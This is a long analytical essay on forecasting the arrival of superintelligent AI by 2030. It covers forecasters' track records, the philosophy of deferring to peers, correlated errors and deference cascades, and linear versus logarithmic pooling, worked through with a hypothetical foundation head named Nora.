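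Even so, powerful AI may fail to arrive by the deadline, as Redwood's 6 percent forecast implied. In November the AI Futures Project's forecasters still expected the superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027, and powerful AI is a harder milestone. By February 2026 Amodei himself gave even odds that powerful AI would arrive within one to three years. If it misses the deadline, Anthropic will have been wrong about the date, and Redwood will have been wrong about much of what happened before then. That result would favour Redwood's 6 percent over an assumed 50 percent by less than two to one.

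### From benchmarks to superintelligence

A good record of forecasting benchmarks gives only limited reason to trust someone's date for ASI, first because the benchmark questions overlap. The 2022 tournament is one of the better tests available. If its four AI outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than people expected, and counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. The true ratio is probably much nearer the lower figure.

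AI forecasters may eventually have longer records than people do. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that developers can limit such a system to information available before a past date, then see how well it predicts what came next. They can repeat this on as many old questions as they like, but none of those questions will be about the arrival of something smarter than people.

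Selection is a problem too. If a thousand people each guess at five questions with even odds, about 31 will get all five right, and everyone will hear about those 31. Kokotajlo became well known partly because of a 2021 post describing AI in 2026, in which he foresaw the rise of chatbots, training runs costing a hundred million dollars and American limits on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten lists some of the post's errors. He was too slow on two events, predicting the export limits for mid-2024 instead of late 2022 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy for 2025 instead of 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that didn't appear. Luck is a poor explanation for so many specific hits, but nobody has counted the detailed predictions from 2021 that failed and were forgotten, so it's hard to say how impressive his record is.

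Forecasting skill also weakens with distance. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which the Hindustan Times article describes, found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is a large advantage, but the end of 2030 is about 1,500 days away. Much of the skill at short range is in extending trends sensibly. But a forecast of ASI depends on what happens when AI does the research itself, which has no past trend to extend.

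The most direct evidence gives no reason to think that the best short-range forecasters share a view about ASI. Among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, those who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the 2025 questions than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, though this result bears less directly on timelines because it concerns risk rather than dates.

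One argument for using track records is that people who ignore them usually fall back on reputation, which has done worse. Researchers count as AI experts largely because they have published at leading conferences, and those who forecast that AI would solve a Millennium-level problem in 2054 had all done so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points to a tournament sponsored by US intelligence from 2011 to 2015, in which scoring people's forecasts identified some who were much better than the rest. The questions were mostly about world affairs, but nobody had identified these forecasters from their job titles.

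This reply seems right, though incomplete. A record can count against a forecaster, as Redwood's revenue forecast does, whereas someone who never gives a number can keep a reputation for insight almost whatever happens. A record also shows *how* a person tends to be wrong. Someone who, like Todd, underestimated benchmarks for years but predicted the slow response of the wider economy well deserves more trust about the economy than about benchmarks.

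The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. The results will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold particular views about the longer term, but they will come too late to help anyone judge a forecast of ASI by 2030.

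## How much one researcher should defer to another

Suppose a researcher gives ASI a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030, then learns that a colleague she respects gives it 25 percent, for the same milestone and under the same conditions. If he tells her something she didn't know about chip production and she moves to 13 percent because of it, she has learned from an argument. Deference is any further move she makes because *he* believes 25 percent.

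If she takes a weighted average of the two figures, she gets 15 percent by giving his a third of the weight and 20 percent by giving it two thirds. So people with quite different theories of deference can end up only five points apart. The choice of theory matters more when she is weighing the views of ten colleagues instead of one, or when her one colleague says 95 percent.

### Splitting the difference

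The usual case for meeting halfway starts from a distinction in Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) between two kinds of adviser, gurus and peers. You trust a guru's judgement completely, so you should believe what you expect the guru would believe if they also had your extra evidence. A peer's conclusions deserve the same weight as your own. If the colleague is the researcher's guru, she should move to 25 percent, or to whatever he would say after hearing what she knows. If he is her peer, she should move to 17.5 percent.

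The argument for 17.5 has two premises. The first is that, before either of them studied the question, she would have thought them equally likely to be nearer the truth if they disagreed. The second is that the disagreement itself gives her no evidence about which of them made the mistake. Elga argues that rejecting this "equal weight view" leads to an absurdity. Suppose the two disagree about twenty questions, none of which has been resolved. If she may favour her own answer each time, she can count his supposed errors and conclude that she is the better forecaster, without having checked any of the answers.

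Weatherson objects that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position that able philosophers reject, so by its own rule its defenders should give it up at least partly. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, answers that a sensible view can call for compromise on many subjects but exempt disagreement itself. This exemption looks a little like special pleading, but it makes no difference to a forecast of ASI.

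Another problem, which Wilson points out in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, is that the order of averaging and updating can matter. Suppose evidence arrives that is three times as likely if ASI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. If the two colleagues average their figures first and then update, they get 39 percent. If each updates first and they then average, they get 37.5 percent. The difference is too small to matter with forecasts this rough, but it shows that plain averaging isn't quite what a perfectly consistent reasoner would do.

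For timelines, the weakest premise is that the two researchers are peers. Forecasters who disagree about ASI usually also disagree about whether benchmarks reflect real work, how fast ideas get harder to find and how much computing power research needs. If one researcher thinks the other is wrong about most of these, she may never have considered him equally reliable about ASI. But unless events have settled some of these questions, she is still judging his reliability by how far he agrees with her.

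### What the evidence itself supports

Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, thinks that the equal weight view leaves out what the evidence actually supports. He accepts that splitting the difference is sometimes right. For example, when two people with equally good views of a close horse race disagree about which horse won, both should suspend judgement. But they have little to go on except a glimpse of the finish, whereas a forecast of ASI rests on a body of data and argument that may support one figure better than another.

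On his "total evidence view", a reasonable belief depends both on that evidence and on what other people have concluded from it. If the evidence, properly assessed, supports 10 percent, the researcher got it right and her colleague made a mistake. She should still give his opinion some weight and perhaps move to 13 percent, but he should come down much further than she goes up.

But she can't tell from her own point of view which of them made the mistake, because he also thinks he read the evidence correctly. If both follow Kelly's advice as they understand it, she stops at 13 percent, he stops at perhaps 22, and one of them is wrong to be so stubborn. Kelly may well be right about which belief the evidence justifies, but that doesn't give her a way to find it.

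His view is more useful as a guide to when opinions should count heavily. The more direct evidence there is on a question, the more it matters who has assessed it correctly, although agreement among enough independent peers can eventually outweigh that evidence. Researchers have plenty of data about today's AI but almost none about what happens once AI does the research, so other people's opinions should carry a fair amount of weight in a forecast of ASI. How much weight depends on how many of those people formed their opinions independently.

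### One vote among many, or a model of one's own

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, goes further than Elga. He argues that on nearly every question, a person's own conviction should count no more than that of any one peer, and should count for practically nothing beside real expertise. (He compares a layperson's judgement to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, the sundial adds nothing.)

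His main argument is that the researcher should give her own estimate and her colleague's equal weight. An outsider who knew only that the two were equally reliable would say 17.5 percent, because over thousands of similar disagreements, averaging each time would do better than leaning towards either of them. The researcher knows everything the outsider knows about their reliability, and the correct answer doesn't depend on which of the two she is. She also can't lower the 17.5 because of her own analysis, since her 10 percent already includes it and she would be counting it twice.

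A modest person still has to decide who the experts are. Lewis gives the example of somebody in the early 1940s asking whether explosives will soon become vastly more powerful. Experts on explosives would have said no, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Somebody asking about ASI could consult published AI researchers, company staff, economists, superforecasters or the few people who forecast timelines for a living, and would get medians decades apart. Choosing between them requires some view of what ASI depends on, which is the judgement that strong modesty was supposed to replace. Lewis accepts that the choice can become very involved, and he recommends having little confidence in any answer if nobody can show that one camp is better placed than the others.

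Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, rejects modesty as a general policy. He thinks people should spend most of their time on the question itself and less on estimating how reliable they and others are, correcting those estimates as results come in. As an example of how deference can be earned, he describes a disagreement with a colleague, Anna Salamon, about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs. He spent about two months writing a lesson, while she wanted to improvise one and see what happened. His lesson failed. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her once she has heard his reasons. He had the more impressive record at the time, so a rule of deferring to the better record wouldn't have helped.

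He also argues against modesty as a general rule. As he understands modesty, a person should describe themselves very vaguely, as somebody who believes their own reasoning is good, and then assume they are as fallible as everyone else who fits that description. By that rule, the first superintelligence would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient, since everyone before it who believed they had superhuman intelligence was deluded. He thinks a good reasoner should use all the evidence, including detailed evidence about how they reason.

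In the comments on a forum copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis replies that Yudkowsky needs two claims to be true. Expert groups must fairly often make mistakes that a careful outsider could avoid, and the outsider must be able to tell when this has happened. Lewis thinks the record of Yudkowsky's community is evidence against the second claim, because he sees one big success, on AI, and little else. Another commenter considers the same record strong.

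That one exception complicates Lewis's argument here, because it concerns AI. If these contrarians saw the importance of AI before the experts did, their views deserve more weight on AI than on other subjects. But recognizing early that a technology will matter is a different skill from predicting when it will arrive, and several people who took ASI seriously early have since changed their predicted dates by decades.

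Yudkowsky seems right that the researcher with the 10 percent estimate should use everything she knows about this particular colleague. But Lewis also seems right that her finding her own argument better doesn't count as knowledge about the colleague, since he would say the same of his.

Yudkowsky's readers don't always take his advice. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* complains that one of his posts, which treated humanity's early death as virtually certain, had a large influence despite containing few substantial arguments, and concludes that people were deferring to him.

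### Disagreement that doesn't go away

Ord applies something like the symmetry argument to the whole field, arguing that its lasting disagreement calls for a broad distribution. He reasons that when you disagree with a peer, the peer sees things more clearly about half the time. He suggests that a mixture of the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be far from the worst choice as a rough substitute for your own distribution.

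Ord's argument counts heavily against someone who says 95 percent or 1 percent, but it gives the researcher no reason to prefer one of her two figures over the other. Constant hazards that give 10 and 25 percent by the end of 2030 both produce very broad curves.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project had already given a reason to discount much of this disagreement. It found nothing close to a consensus among experts and thought most of them had not considered AGI forecasting very deeply, citing how much their survey answers change with the framing of the questions. Its members concluded that they needed to make their own forecast.

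They are surely right that a quick answer to a survey shouldn't count as much as months of work. But Lewis rightly warns that if we dismiss one group of experts, another may take its place. If we leave out everyone who has only answered a survey, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra, Erdil and Ord remain, and they still disagree by many years after thinking hard about the question. So the reply reduces the number of experts to consider without removing the disagreement that worries Ord.

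Kokotajlo uses the experts in a more limited way, to decide whether the question deserves a detailed model. He thinks such a model is appropriate only after simpler checks, such as whether AGI is possible and whether serious experts take it seriously. AGI can pass that last check even if the experts disagree about the date. This seems a sensible division of labour between experts and models, but it gives no guidance when two people have built models and got different results.

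### Reasons to give a colleague more weight, or less

Lewis suggests a question for anyone tempted to overrule an expert: "How are you better?" A researcher can use a colleague's shortcoming as a reason to give his view less weight than her own only if she doesn't share it. For example, she can't discount his view because he has no record of forecasting ASI, since she has none either.

A researcher should usually defer more to someone who has spent longer on the question, provided that time went to the part that matters. Cotra, for example, has written that she deferred heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research. They understood the arguments she considered most important about as well as she did, and they had far more practical experience with the best AI systems, which she wasn't using regularly in her own work. Her years of thinking about timelines still had some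 value, but the most useful new evidence was coming from hands-on work.

Private evidence can justify a large move. If the colleague has seen an unreleased model, his 25 percent may be her only access to that information, and on this point she should treat him as a guru. If she knows something that he doesn't, Lewis says she should estimate what well-informed people would think once they had seen her evidence, allowing for people's tendency to overrate their own discoveries. Better still, she can show them the evidence. If their estimates barely change, it was probably weaker than she thought.

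A researcher's incentives matter to the extent that they would lead him to give the same forecast whatever he had found. Suppose he would say "soon" 90 percent of the time if his evidence were good and 80 percent of the time if it were bad. He is then only about 1.1 times as likely to say it when his evidence is good, so hearing it should hardly change a colleague's estimate, even if he is sincere. His record on shorter-range questions also deserves some weight, but good short-range forecasters show no sign of agreeing about ASI.

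Experts may agree partly because people who disagree tend not to enter their field. String theorists know more than anyone about whether string theory is true, but few would have joined the field if they had thought it false. In the PhilPapers Survey, about 70 percent of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16 percent of all respondents. Similarly, somebody who thinks ASI is a century away is unlikely to spend a career forecasting it, which partly explains why full-time forecasters agree that it could come soon. A forecaster's beliefs before joining the field can help show whether selection explains their current view. In 2021, Lifland's median was 2060, so selection for early dates can't explain his present view, although his colleagues' influence might explain some of it.

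She also has to check whether she has already counted his arguments. Suppose she finds his reasons twice as likely to hold if ASI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. That takes her own figure from 10 to about 18 percent. If she then averages it with his 25 percent, she reaches 21.6. But if she averages the two original figures first, getting 17.5, and applies the argument afterwards, she reaches almost 30. She would then be more confident than he is, even though only his reasons and his figure had moved her. It is safer to let the arguments change her independent impression first and to defer, if at all, only at the end.

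People who think an argument persuaded them may partly be deferring to the person who made it. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* describes hearing that AI is a certain number of years away for some list of technical reasons. The listener believes the reasons were persuasive, when really they were an excuse to trust the speaker. The speaker also chose which reasons to mention, and may not have volunteered the counterarguments.

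Another commenter describes the opposite habit, which he calls "anti-deference". If a community has stopped taking Gary Marcus seriously, its members may hear him say that AGI is far off and become *more* confident that it is near. That would make sense only if Marcus were more likely to say this when AGI was near than when it was far off. If his opinion carries no information, they should leave their estimates unchanged.

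### Ten forecasters who count as 1.6

Now suppose ten colleagues all say 25 percent. If their errors were independent, many would cancel out when the forecasts were averaged, and the typical error of the average would be less than a third of one person's. But people who use the same data, read the same reports and talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares.

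Let each of *n* forecasters have an error with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of their average is

(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

If *m* forecasters were fully independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, this is 10/6.4, or about 1.6.

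| Correlation between errors | Ten forecasters count as | A hundred count as | The most that any number can count as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, going from ten forecasters to a hundred adds almost no information. Two forecasters whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 count as 1.8 independent forecasters, more than the ten do at 0.6. A researcher who has heard from several members of one circle would therefore learn more from one good forecaster outside it than from the rest of the circle.

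The correlation in the formula is between people's *errors*, which is different from how much they agree. If ten people agree because they are all correct, there is no reason to discount their agreement. Nobody can measure the correlation for ASI, since no errors are known yet, so 0.6 is only an illustration, though not an unreasonable one for a group that shares a model. On shorter-term questions, whole groups have missed in the same direction, as both the superforecasters and the domain experts did on all four resolved AI questions in the 2022 tournament.

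How far the researcher should move toward the group depends on whether her errors are correlated with theirs. If her errors are unrelated to theirs and everyone is equally accurate, she should count herself as one forecaster and the ten as 1.6, which takes her from 10 percent to about 19. Treating the ten as independent would have taken her to nearly 24. But if her errors are as closely correlated with theirs as theirs are with each other, all eleven forecasts deserve the same weight, and she should move to nearly 24 percent. In that case, the correlation only makes the average much less reliable than an average of eleven independent forecasts would be. So if she shares the group's assumptions, she can't use them as a reason to ignore its forecasts.

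### How a group can fool itself

The formula takes the correlation as given, but deference can create it. Lewis gives an example with three people, and the same happens with the figures used here. The colleague says 25 percent and never changes his mind. Nine other people look at the evidence, and each independently forms an impression of 10 percent. They speak in turn, and each announces the average of their own impression and all the figures they have heard.

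The first of the nine averages the colleague's 25 percent with their own 10 percent and announces 17.5 percent. The next averages 25, 17.5 and their own 10, which is 17.5 again, and everyone after that gets the same result. Nine people have now said 17.5 and one has said 25, so an observer who averages the public figures gets about 18 percent, while the ten impressions behind them average 11.5 percent. The rule everyone followed sounds reasonable, but each person who announced 17.5 passed on the colleague's opinion again.

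This is a deference cascade. It creates a false consensus and also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the colleague later finds a mistake in his work and drops to 10 percent, the nine should drop as well, but some of them won't hear about it and others will have forgotten that their figure depended on his. The economists Anderson and Holt produced similar cascades in the laboratory. In some of them, a few misleading early signals started a run of wrong decisions that continued despite better signals later.

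A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* reports unpublished simulations of a crowd guessing the weight of a cow. People guess in sequence, and each combines what they see with the average guess so far. The more they defer to that average, the more slowly the crowd approaches the true weight. Yet individuals were most accurate when the average made up about 78 percent of their guess. The results depend on the details of the model, but in general, deferring probably makes your own guess more accurate while making it less useful to everyone else.

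The solution is to keep two numbers. Lewis recommends distinguishing the probability "by my lights" from the probability "all things considered", called here the independent impression and the all-things-considered view. The researcher would tell people that her independent impression is 10 percent and that her all-things-considered view, the one she would bet on, is 17.5 percent. Other forecasters should use the 10 percent, because they can add the colleague's opinion themselves, while someone making plans should use the 17.5 percent.

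Keeping the estimate from one's own model separate from the estimate one acts on also makes it easier to work on an unpopular idea. Lewis cites the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theory because the profession needs people to explore different ones, but thinks that a dictator should follow the consensus. A forecaster could spend years developing a model that puts the chance of ASI by 2030 at 2 percent and still plan around a figure much closer to other forecasters' estimates.

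### What forecasters say they do

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) argued that people often announced their timelines without saying where they got them. Its author suspected that everything the community knew about the subject might come from the same ten or so people. Repetition would then make everyone too confident, and groups of friends would converge on a date for no good reason. The author recommended saying things like "I just defer to [name]", or admitting to having no independent view and not knowing whom to trust.

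To find out whom people did trust, the author helped run a survey that October. It asked respondents to name the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, in order, and 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered. Respondents most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, came next. The survey is a rare record of who was influencing whom, but it is four years old, and because anyone could take part, the sample probably doesn't represent even those forums.

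The experts' views overlap more than a count of names suggests. The organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rested on similar assumptions. Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, and gave a median of 2050, according to the AI Futures Project. By 2023 her median had moved to about 2036, so anyone still using the 2050 date was relying on a forecast she had dropped.

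The respondents who named themselves may not have been very independent either. One said afterwards that they had probably claimed an "inside view" when they really had confusion, some objections to other people's methods, and beliefs absorbed from the people around them. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced this respondent more than they thought either method deserved. People find it embarrassing to admit that they have no view of their own, so the survey probably understates deference.

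Cotra later deferred to Greenblatt, and Kokotajlo also gave some weight to Greenblatt's opinion in August 2026, when he lengthened his estimate of how long the AI speed-up for programmers takes to double. Somebody who now defers equally to all three is giving Greenblatt a good deal more than a third of the weight, probably without meaning to.

The comment on Ord's essay that is probably by Greenblatt is an example of better practice. The commenter keeps the figures close to an independent impression to avoid deference cascades, but admits that the impression isn't fully independent because their views come from talking to a wide range of people. That must be true of nearly everyone. Forecasters can't recover what they would have thought if they had never met another forecaster, but they can at least leave out the last adjustment they would make only because somebody else's number was different.

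### Deferring on a parameter or on the date

When Kokotajlo deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on how fast the speed-up is growing, he changed that one input and kept his own figures for the others, rather than averaging his date with theirs. In the simple uplift model, the change moves the predicted arrival of the automated coder about six months later.

Deferring on a parameter can give a very different answer from deferring on the result. Suppose the researcher got her 10 percent by giving an automated coder a 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and, if it does, ASI a 25 percent chance of following by the end of 2030. Her colleague got his 25 percent by giving each step a 50 percent chance. (To keep the arithmetic simple, both ignore the chance that the coder comes later and ASI still arrives in time.) If he has studied the gap between the two milestones much more closely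 than she has, she should adopt his 50 percent for that step and keep her own 40 percent for the coder, which gives 20 percent. If his expertise is in coding, she should adopt only his figure for the coder, which gives 12.5 percent.

Two forecasters can agree on the probability of ASI and still have a lot to learn from each other. Suppose one gives the coder 80 percent and the second step 25 percent, while the other gives 25 and 80. Both arrive at 20 percent for ASI, so neither would see a reason to defer on the final figure. But if each is the better judge of the step they are more optimistic about, the best estimate is 64 percent, and if each is the better judge of the other step, it is about 6 percent.

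Lewis suggests something similar for questions where it is hard to identify the experts. A person can use their own judgement to work out which considerations matter and how they fit together, then defer to specialists on each one. He says astronomers were once the wrong people to ask whether space travel was possible. They agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration a rocket would need, but they didn't know whether anyone could produce it. Likewise, an economist may be the right person to ask how quickly spending on chips can grow, but not when ASI will arrive.

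This kind of deference is also easier to undo. If a better survey shows that the speed-up is doubling faster than Kokotajlo assumed, he knows which number to change. Someone who had moved their final date halfway towards Lifland's wouldn't know how much of that move to reverse.

But a forecaster's final figure can include things that aren't in any of the parameters. Lifland, for example, allows extra time for unidentified mistakes in the model, which someone who copied all his inputs would miss. So the researcher may want to give her colleague's total some weight even after adopting his figure for the gap. If she averages her new 20 percent with his 25, she gets 22.5, the same as if she had also given his estimate for the coder half the weight. She should do that only if she trusts him on coding too, or thinks his total reflects something the two steps leave out.

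## Combining forecasts into a timeline of one's own

Nora, a hypothetical reader who runs a small foundation, is deciding on 1 December 2026 whether to fund a training programme that will produce its benefits at the end of 2030. She wants to know how likely ASI is to arrive before then. She has read a lot of forecasts and doesn't want to just adopt the one she read last.

She first writes down exactly what she is forecasting. Her milestone is ASI as the AI Futures Project defines it, and her deadline is 31 December 2030. She wants a forecast for the actual world, including any slowdown, because that is where the programme has to work.

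She writes down her independent impression before converting anyone else's figures. She puts the chance that AI takes over AI research by the end of 2029 at 30 percent and, if it does, the chance that ASI follows by the deadline at one in three, which gives a 10 percent chance of ASI by the deadline. She would have gone higher if Naam hadn't made her doubt that benchmark gains carry over to real research. Naam gives no probability of ASI, so she can't average his view with anyone's, but his argument still affects the result by lowering her own figure.

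### Three outside views on one scale

Nora looks for forecasters who would be wrong for different reasons. The AI Futures Project extrapolates measurements of AI research, Metaculus pools the opinions of a large crowd, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel draws on several professions. She leaves out Alexander, who mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and Ord, whose broad distribution is largely a response to other people's disagreement and so already partly combines their views.

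None of her three sources has published the figure she needs, so she converts what they have published. She estimates from the AI Futures Project's range for TED-AI that there is about a 60 percent chance of ASI by the end of 2030 without a slowdown. She thinks there is a one in four chance of a slowdown long enough to cut that to 20 percent, which gives 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. For each of the other two, she estimates the chance that the milestone it forecasts will be reached by 2030, then lowers that estimate to allow for the gap between the milestone and ASI. These conversions are her guesses, and the groups might reject them.

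| Source | Published forecast | ASI by the end of 2030 | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nora's impression | None | 10% | 25% |
| AI Futures Project | TED-AI before 2028: 35–65%, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | 50% | 30% |
| Metaculus | "General AI": median October 2032 | 25% | 20% |
| Expert panel | Non-physical occupations: about 20% by 2039 | 5% | 25% |

Nora gives the AI Futures Project the most weight because it has studied the question longest and has the newest evidence. She counts its six forecasters as one source because they share a model. She sets all the weights before calculating anything, so that she can't pick weights that give the answer she wants and justify them afterwards.

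### Two ways to average

A pooling method is any rule for combining several probabilities into one, given a weight for each. Researchers have studied two such methods far more than any others, according to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021).

The linear pool is the ordinary weighted average. If each forecaster *i* gives a probability *p*ᵢ and has a weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled probability is

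*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

The logarithmic pool averages log odds instead. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 25 percent means odds of 1 to 3. The rule is

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *w*₁ ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] + … + *w*ₙ ln[*p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ)].

With equal weights, this amounts to taking the geometric mean of the *n* odds (*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, 2024), which is the *n*th root of their product.

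Nora's three outside figures are 5, 25 and 50 percent. With equal weights, their linear pool is about 27 percent. Their logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of their odds, which are 1/19, 1/3 and 1. These multiply to 1/57, and the cube root of that is about 0.26, which is a probability of about 21 percent. For two forecasters who say 10 and 25 percent, the linear pool is 17.5 percent and the logarithmic pool about 16.

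The logarithmic pool is lower in both cases because it gives more weight to small probabilities. If the forecaster who said 5 percent had said 0.001 percent, the linear pool of the three would fall only from 27 to 25 percent, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 21 to 1.5 percent. If one forecaster said exactly zero, the logarithmic pool would be zero, whatever the others said.

With all four of her figures and the weights she chose, Nora gets 24 percent from the linear pool and 18 percent from the logarithmic pool.

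### Which rule suits a timeline

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay in favour of the linear pool, argues that the logarithmic pool can produce probabilities that don't sum to 100 percent. Suppose exactly one of three companies will build ASI first. Three forecasters each give a different company 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. Averaging the log odds gives each company 32.5 percent, for a total of about 97 percent. The linear pool gives each a third.

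An analyst can rescale the logarithmic results so that they add up to 100 percent, but the answer then depends on how finely the question divides the future. Nora's logarithmic pool gives an 18 percent chance by the end of 2030 if the only other option is "later or never". If she instead divides the future into seven periods, pools each one and rescales, the chance is 19 percent.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* also describes a situation in which the linear pool is exactly right: one of several models is roughly correct, the others add nothing useful, and you don't know which is which. If each model is equally likely to be the roughly correct one, your probability should be the plain average of theirs.

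The case for the logarithmic pool is that it combines evidence more consistently. The linear average of 10 and 25 percent gave different answers depending on whether the forecasts were averaged before or after learning something new. With the logarithmic pool, evidence that is three times as likely if ASI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't leads to 36.6 percent in either order. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) interprets logarithmic pooling as averaging the forecasters' evidence, and cites tests in which it performed very well on real data. It also argues that the choice of pooling method should depend on how the forecasts will be scored. The logarithmic pool naturally suits a score that penalizes confident mistakes very heavily.

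A commenter on the essay simulated forecasters who all watched the same evidence but stopped at different times. Averaging log odds did better, because the more extreme probabilities usually came from those who had watched longest. Something similar could be true of ASI forecasts if the people with extreme views have seen unreleased systems. But people may also hold extreme views because they trust one argument too much, and the simulation doesn't include anyone like that.

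For a timeline, the linear pool seems the better default. People who forecast ASI disagree about how the world works, for example whether AI will speed up AI research or whether an essential idea is missing. Their forecasts are more like rival models, of which at most one is roughly correct, than like estimates based on different parts of the same evidence. The linear pool also suits Nora's decision. If the programme is worthless once ASI arrives, its expected value falls linearly as the probability of ASI rises, so her best estimate of that value is the weighted average of the values each forecast implies.

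She had picked the linear pool in advance, so her figure is 24 percent. She keeps the 18 percent figure as a reminder that a reasonable person could use the other rule.

### Pushing the result away from 50 percent

Some analysts then extremize the pooled figure, which means moving it towards 0 or 100 percent, whichever is nearer. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, Nora's 24 percent would become 15 percent.

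Moving an average probability closer to 0% or 100% can improve it. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites work by Hora and by Ranjan and Gneiting showing that linear pools, which are weighted averages of forecasts, are on average not extreme enough. If ten people each have a different clue pointing the same way, each of them is right to be cautious, but someone with all ten clues could be much more confident. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) models this mathematically. On any non-trivial problem in the model, a small shift towards the nearer extreme is more likely to help than to harm, though it won't always help.

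However, which way to push the combined forecast depends on where the forecasters started, which need not be 50 percent. Suppose two people each find independent evidence and both end up at 25 percent. If they started at 50 percent, each has evidence of 3 to 1 against, and the combined forecast should be 10 percent, lower than either forecast alone. If they started at 10 percent, each has evidence of 3 to 1 in favour, and the combined forecast should be 50 percent, higher than either alone.

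A card game shows that no formula based on the forecasts alone can be right every time. Someone deals a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each, and the highest card wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each gives the third player a 50 percent chance of winning. A player holding the king would have given the third player no chance, so the third player must have the king and is certain to win. Averaging the two forecasts gives 50 percent, and extremizing leaves that unchanged.

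Extremizing makes sense when forecasters have different information and the same group's past pooled forecasts were too close to 50 percent, so that its record shows how large an adjustment would have helped. Nora's case meets neither condition, because her sources share much of their evidence and nobody has a record of forecasting ASI. The nearest available record suggests that extremizing would have made the forecast worse. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 9.3 percent chance to the result that AI achieved on the MATH test, and raising the odds to the power of 1.5 would have lowered that to 3.2 percent.

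She keeps her figure at 24 percent. She might have reason to raise it if she thought each source had independently found evidence for early ASI, but two of her four figures are 10 percent or lower, and she doesn't know what starting point she would use.

### How far the weights move the answer

Nora now recalculates with different weights to see how much her choice mattered. When she changes one source's weight, she keeps the other weights in the same proportions to one another.

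| Weights | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As chosen | 24% | 18% |
| Equal | 22.5% | 17% |
| Her own impression gets 50% | 19% | 15% |
| The expert panel gets 60% | 15% | 10% |
| The AI Futures Project gets nothing | 12.5% | 10% |
| The AI Futures Project gets 60% | 35% | 30% |

The weight given to the AI Futures Project affects the result most. Raising it by ten points raises the linear pool by almost four. Switching between the two rules changes the result by about two to six points, while plausible changes in the weights move it by more than twenty.

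Weights can matter more than the pooling rule on resolved questions, too. One comparison of pooling methods on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions measured the average squared error of the forecasts, where lower is better. Averaging log odds instead of probabilities reduced the error from 0.138 to 0.130, while averaging probabilities but giving more weight to recent forecasts reduced it to 0.122. This is a reason to give more weight to the AI Futures Project's figure, which is several months newer than the other two outside views. But a recent forecast is only better if its author has interpreted the new evidence correctly, and the new evidence here is mostly one METR report.

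### A whole curve instead of a median

Nora also wants to know what happens after 2030. Averaging the four medians wouldn't give her the probability that ASI arrives in the next four years, or the probability that it never arrives. The average also depends far too much on distant dates. She estimates the medians at about 2043 for herself, 2030 for the AI Futures Project, 2035 for Metaculus and 2068 for the panel, and with her weights they average 2044. If the panel's median were 2150 instead of 2068, the average would move to about 2065, even if nobody's probabilities for the years before 2060 had changed.

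Averaging other percentiles causes a similar problem. The four dates by which her sources give ASI a 10 percent chance average out at about the end of 2030. But the AI Futures Project, which has 30 percent of the weight, gives ASI a 50 percent chance by then. That alone adds 15 percentage points to the combined chance, so the combined chance reaches 10 percent earlier than the average date. The average is too late because the panel's late date offsets the AI Futures Project's early one.

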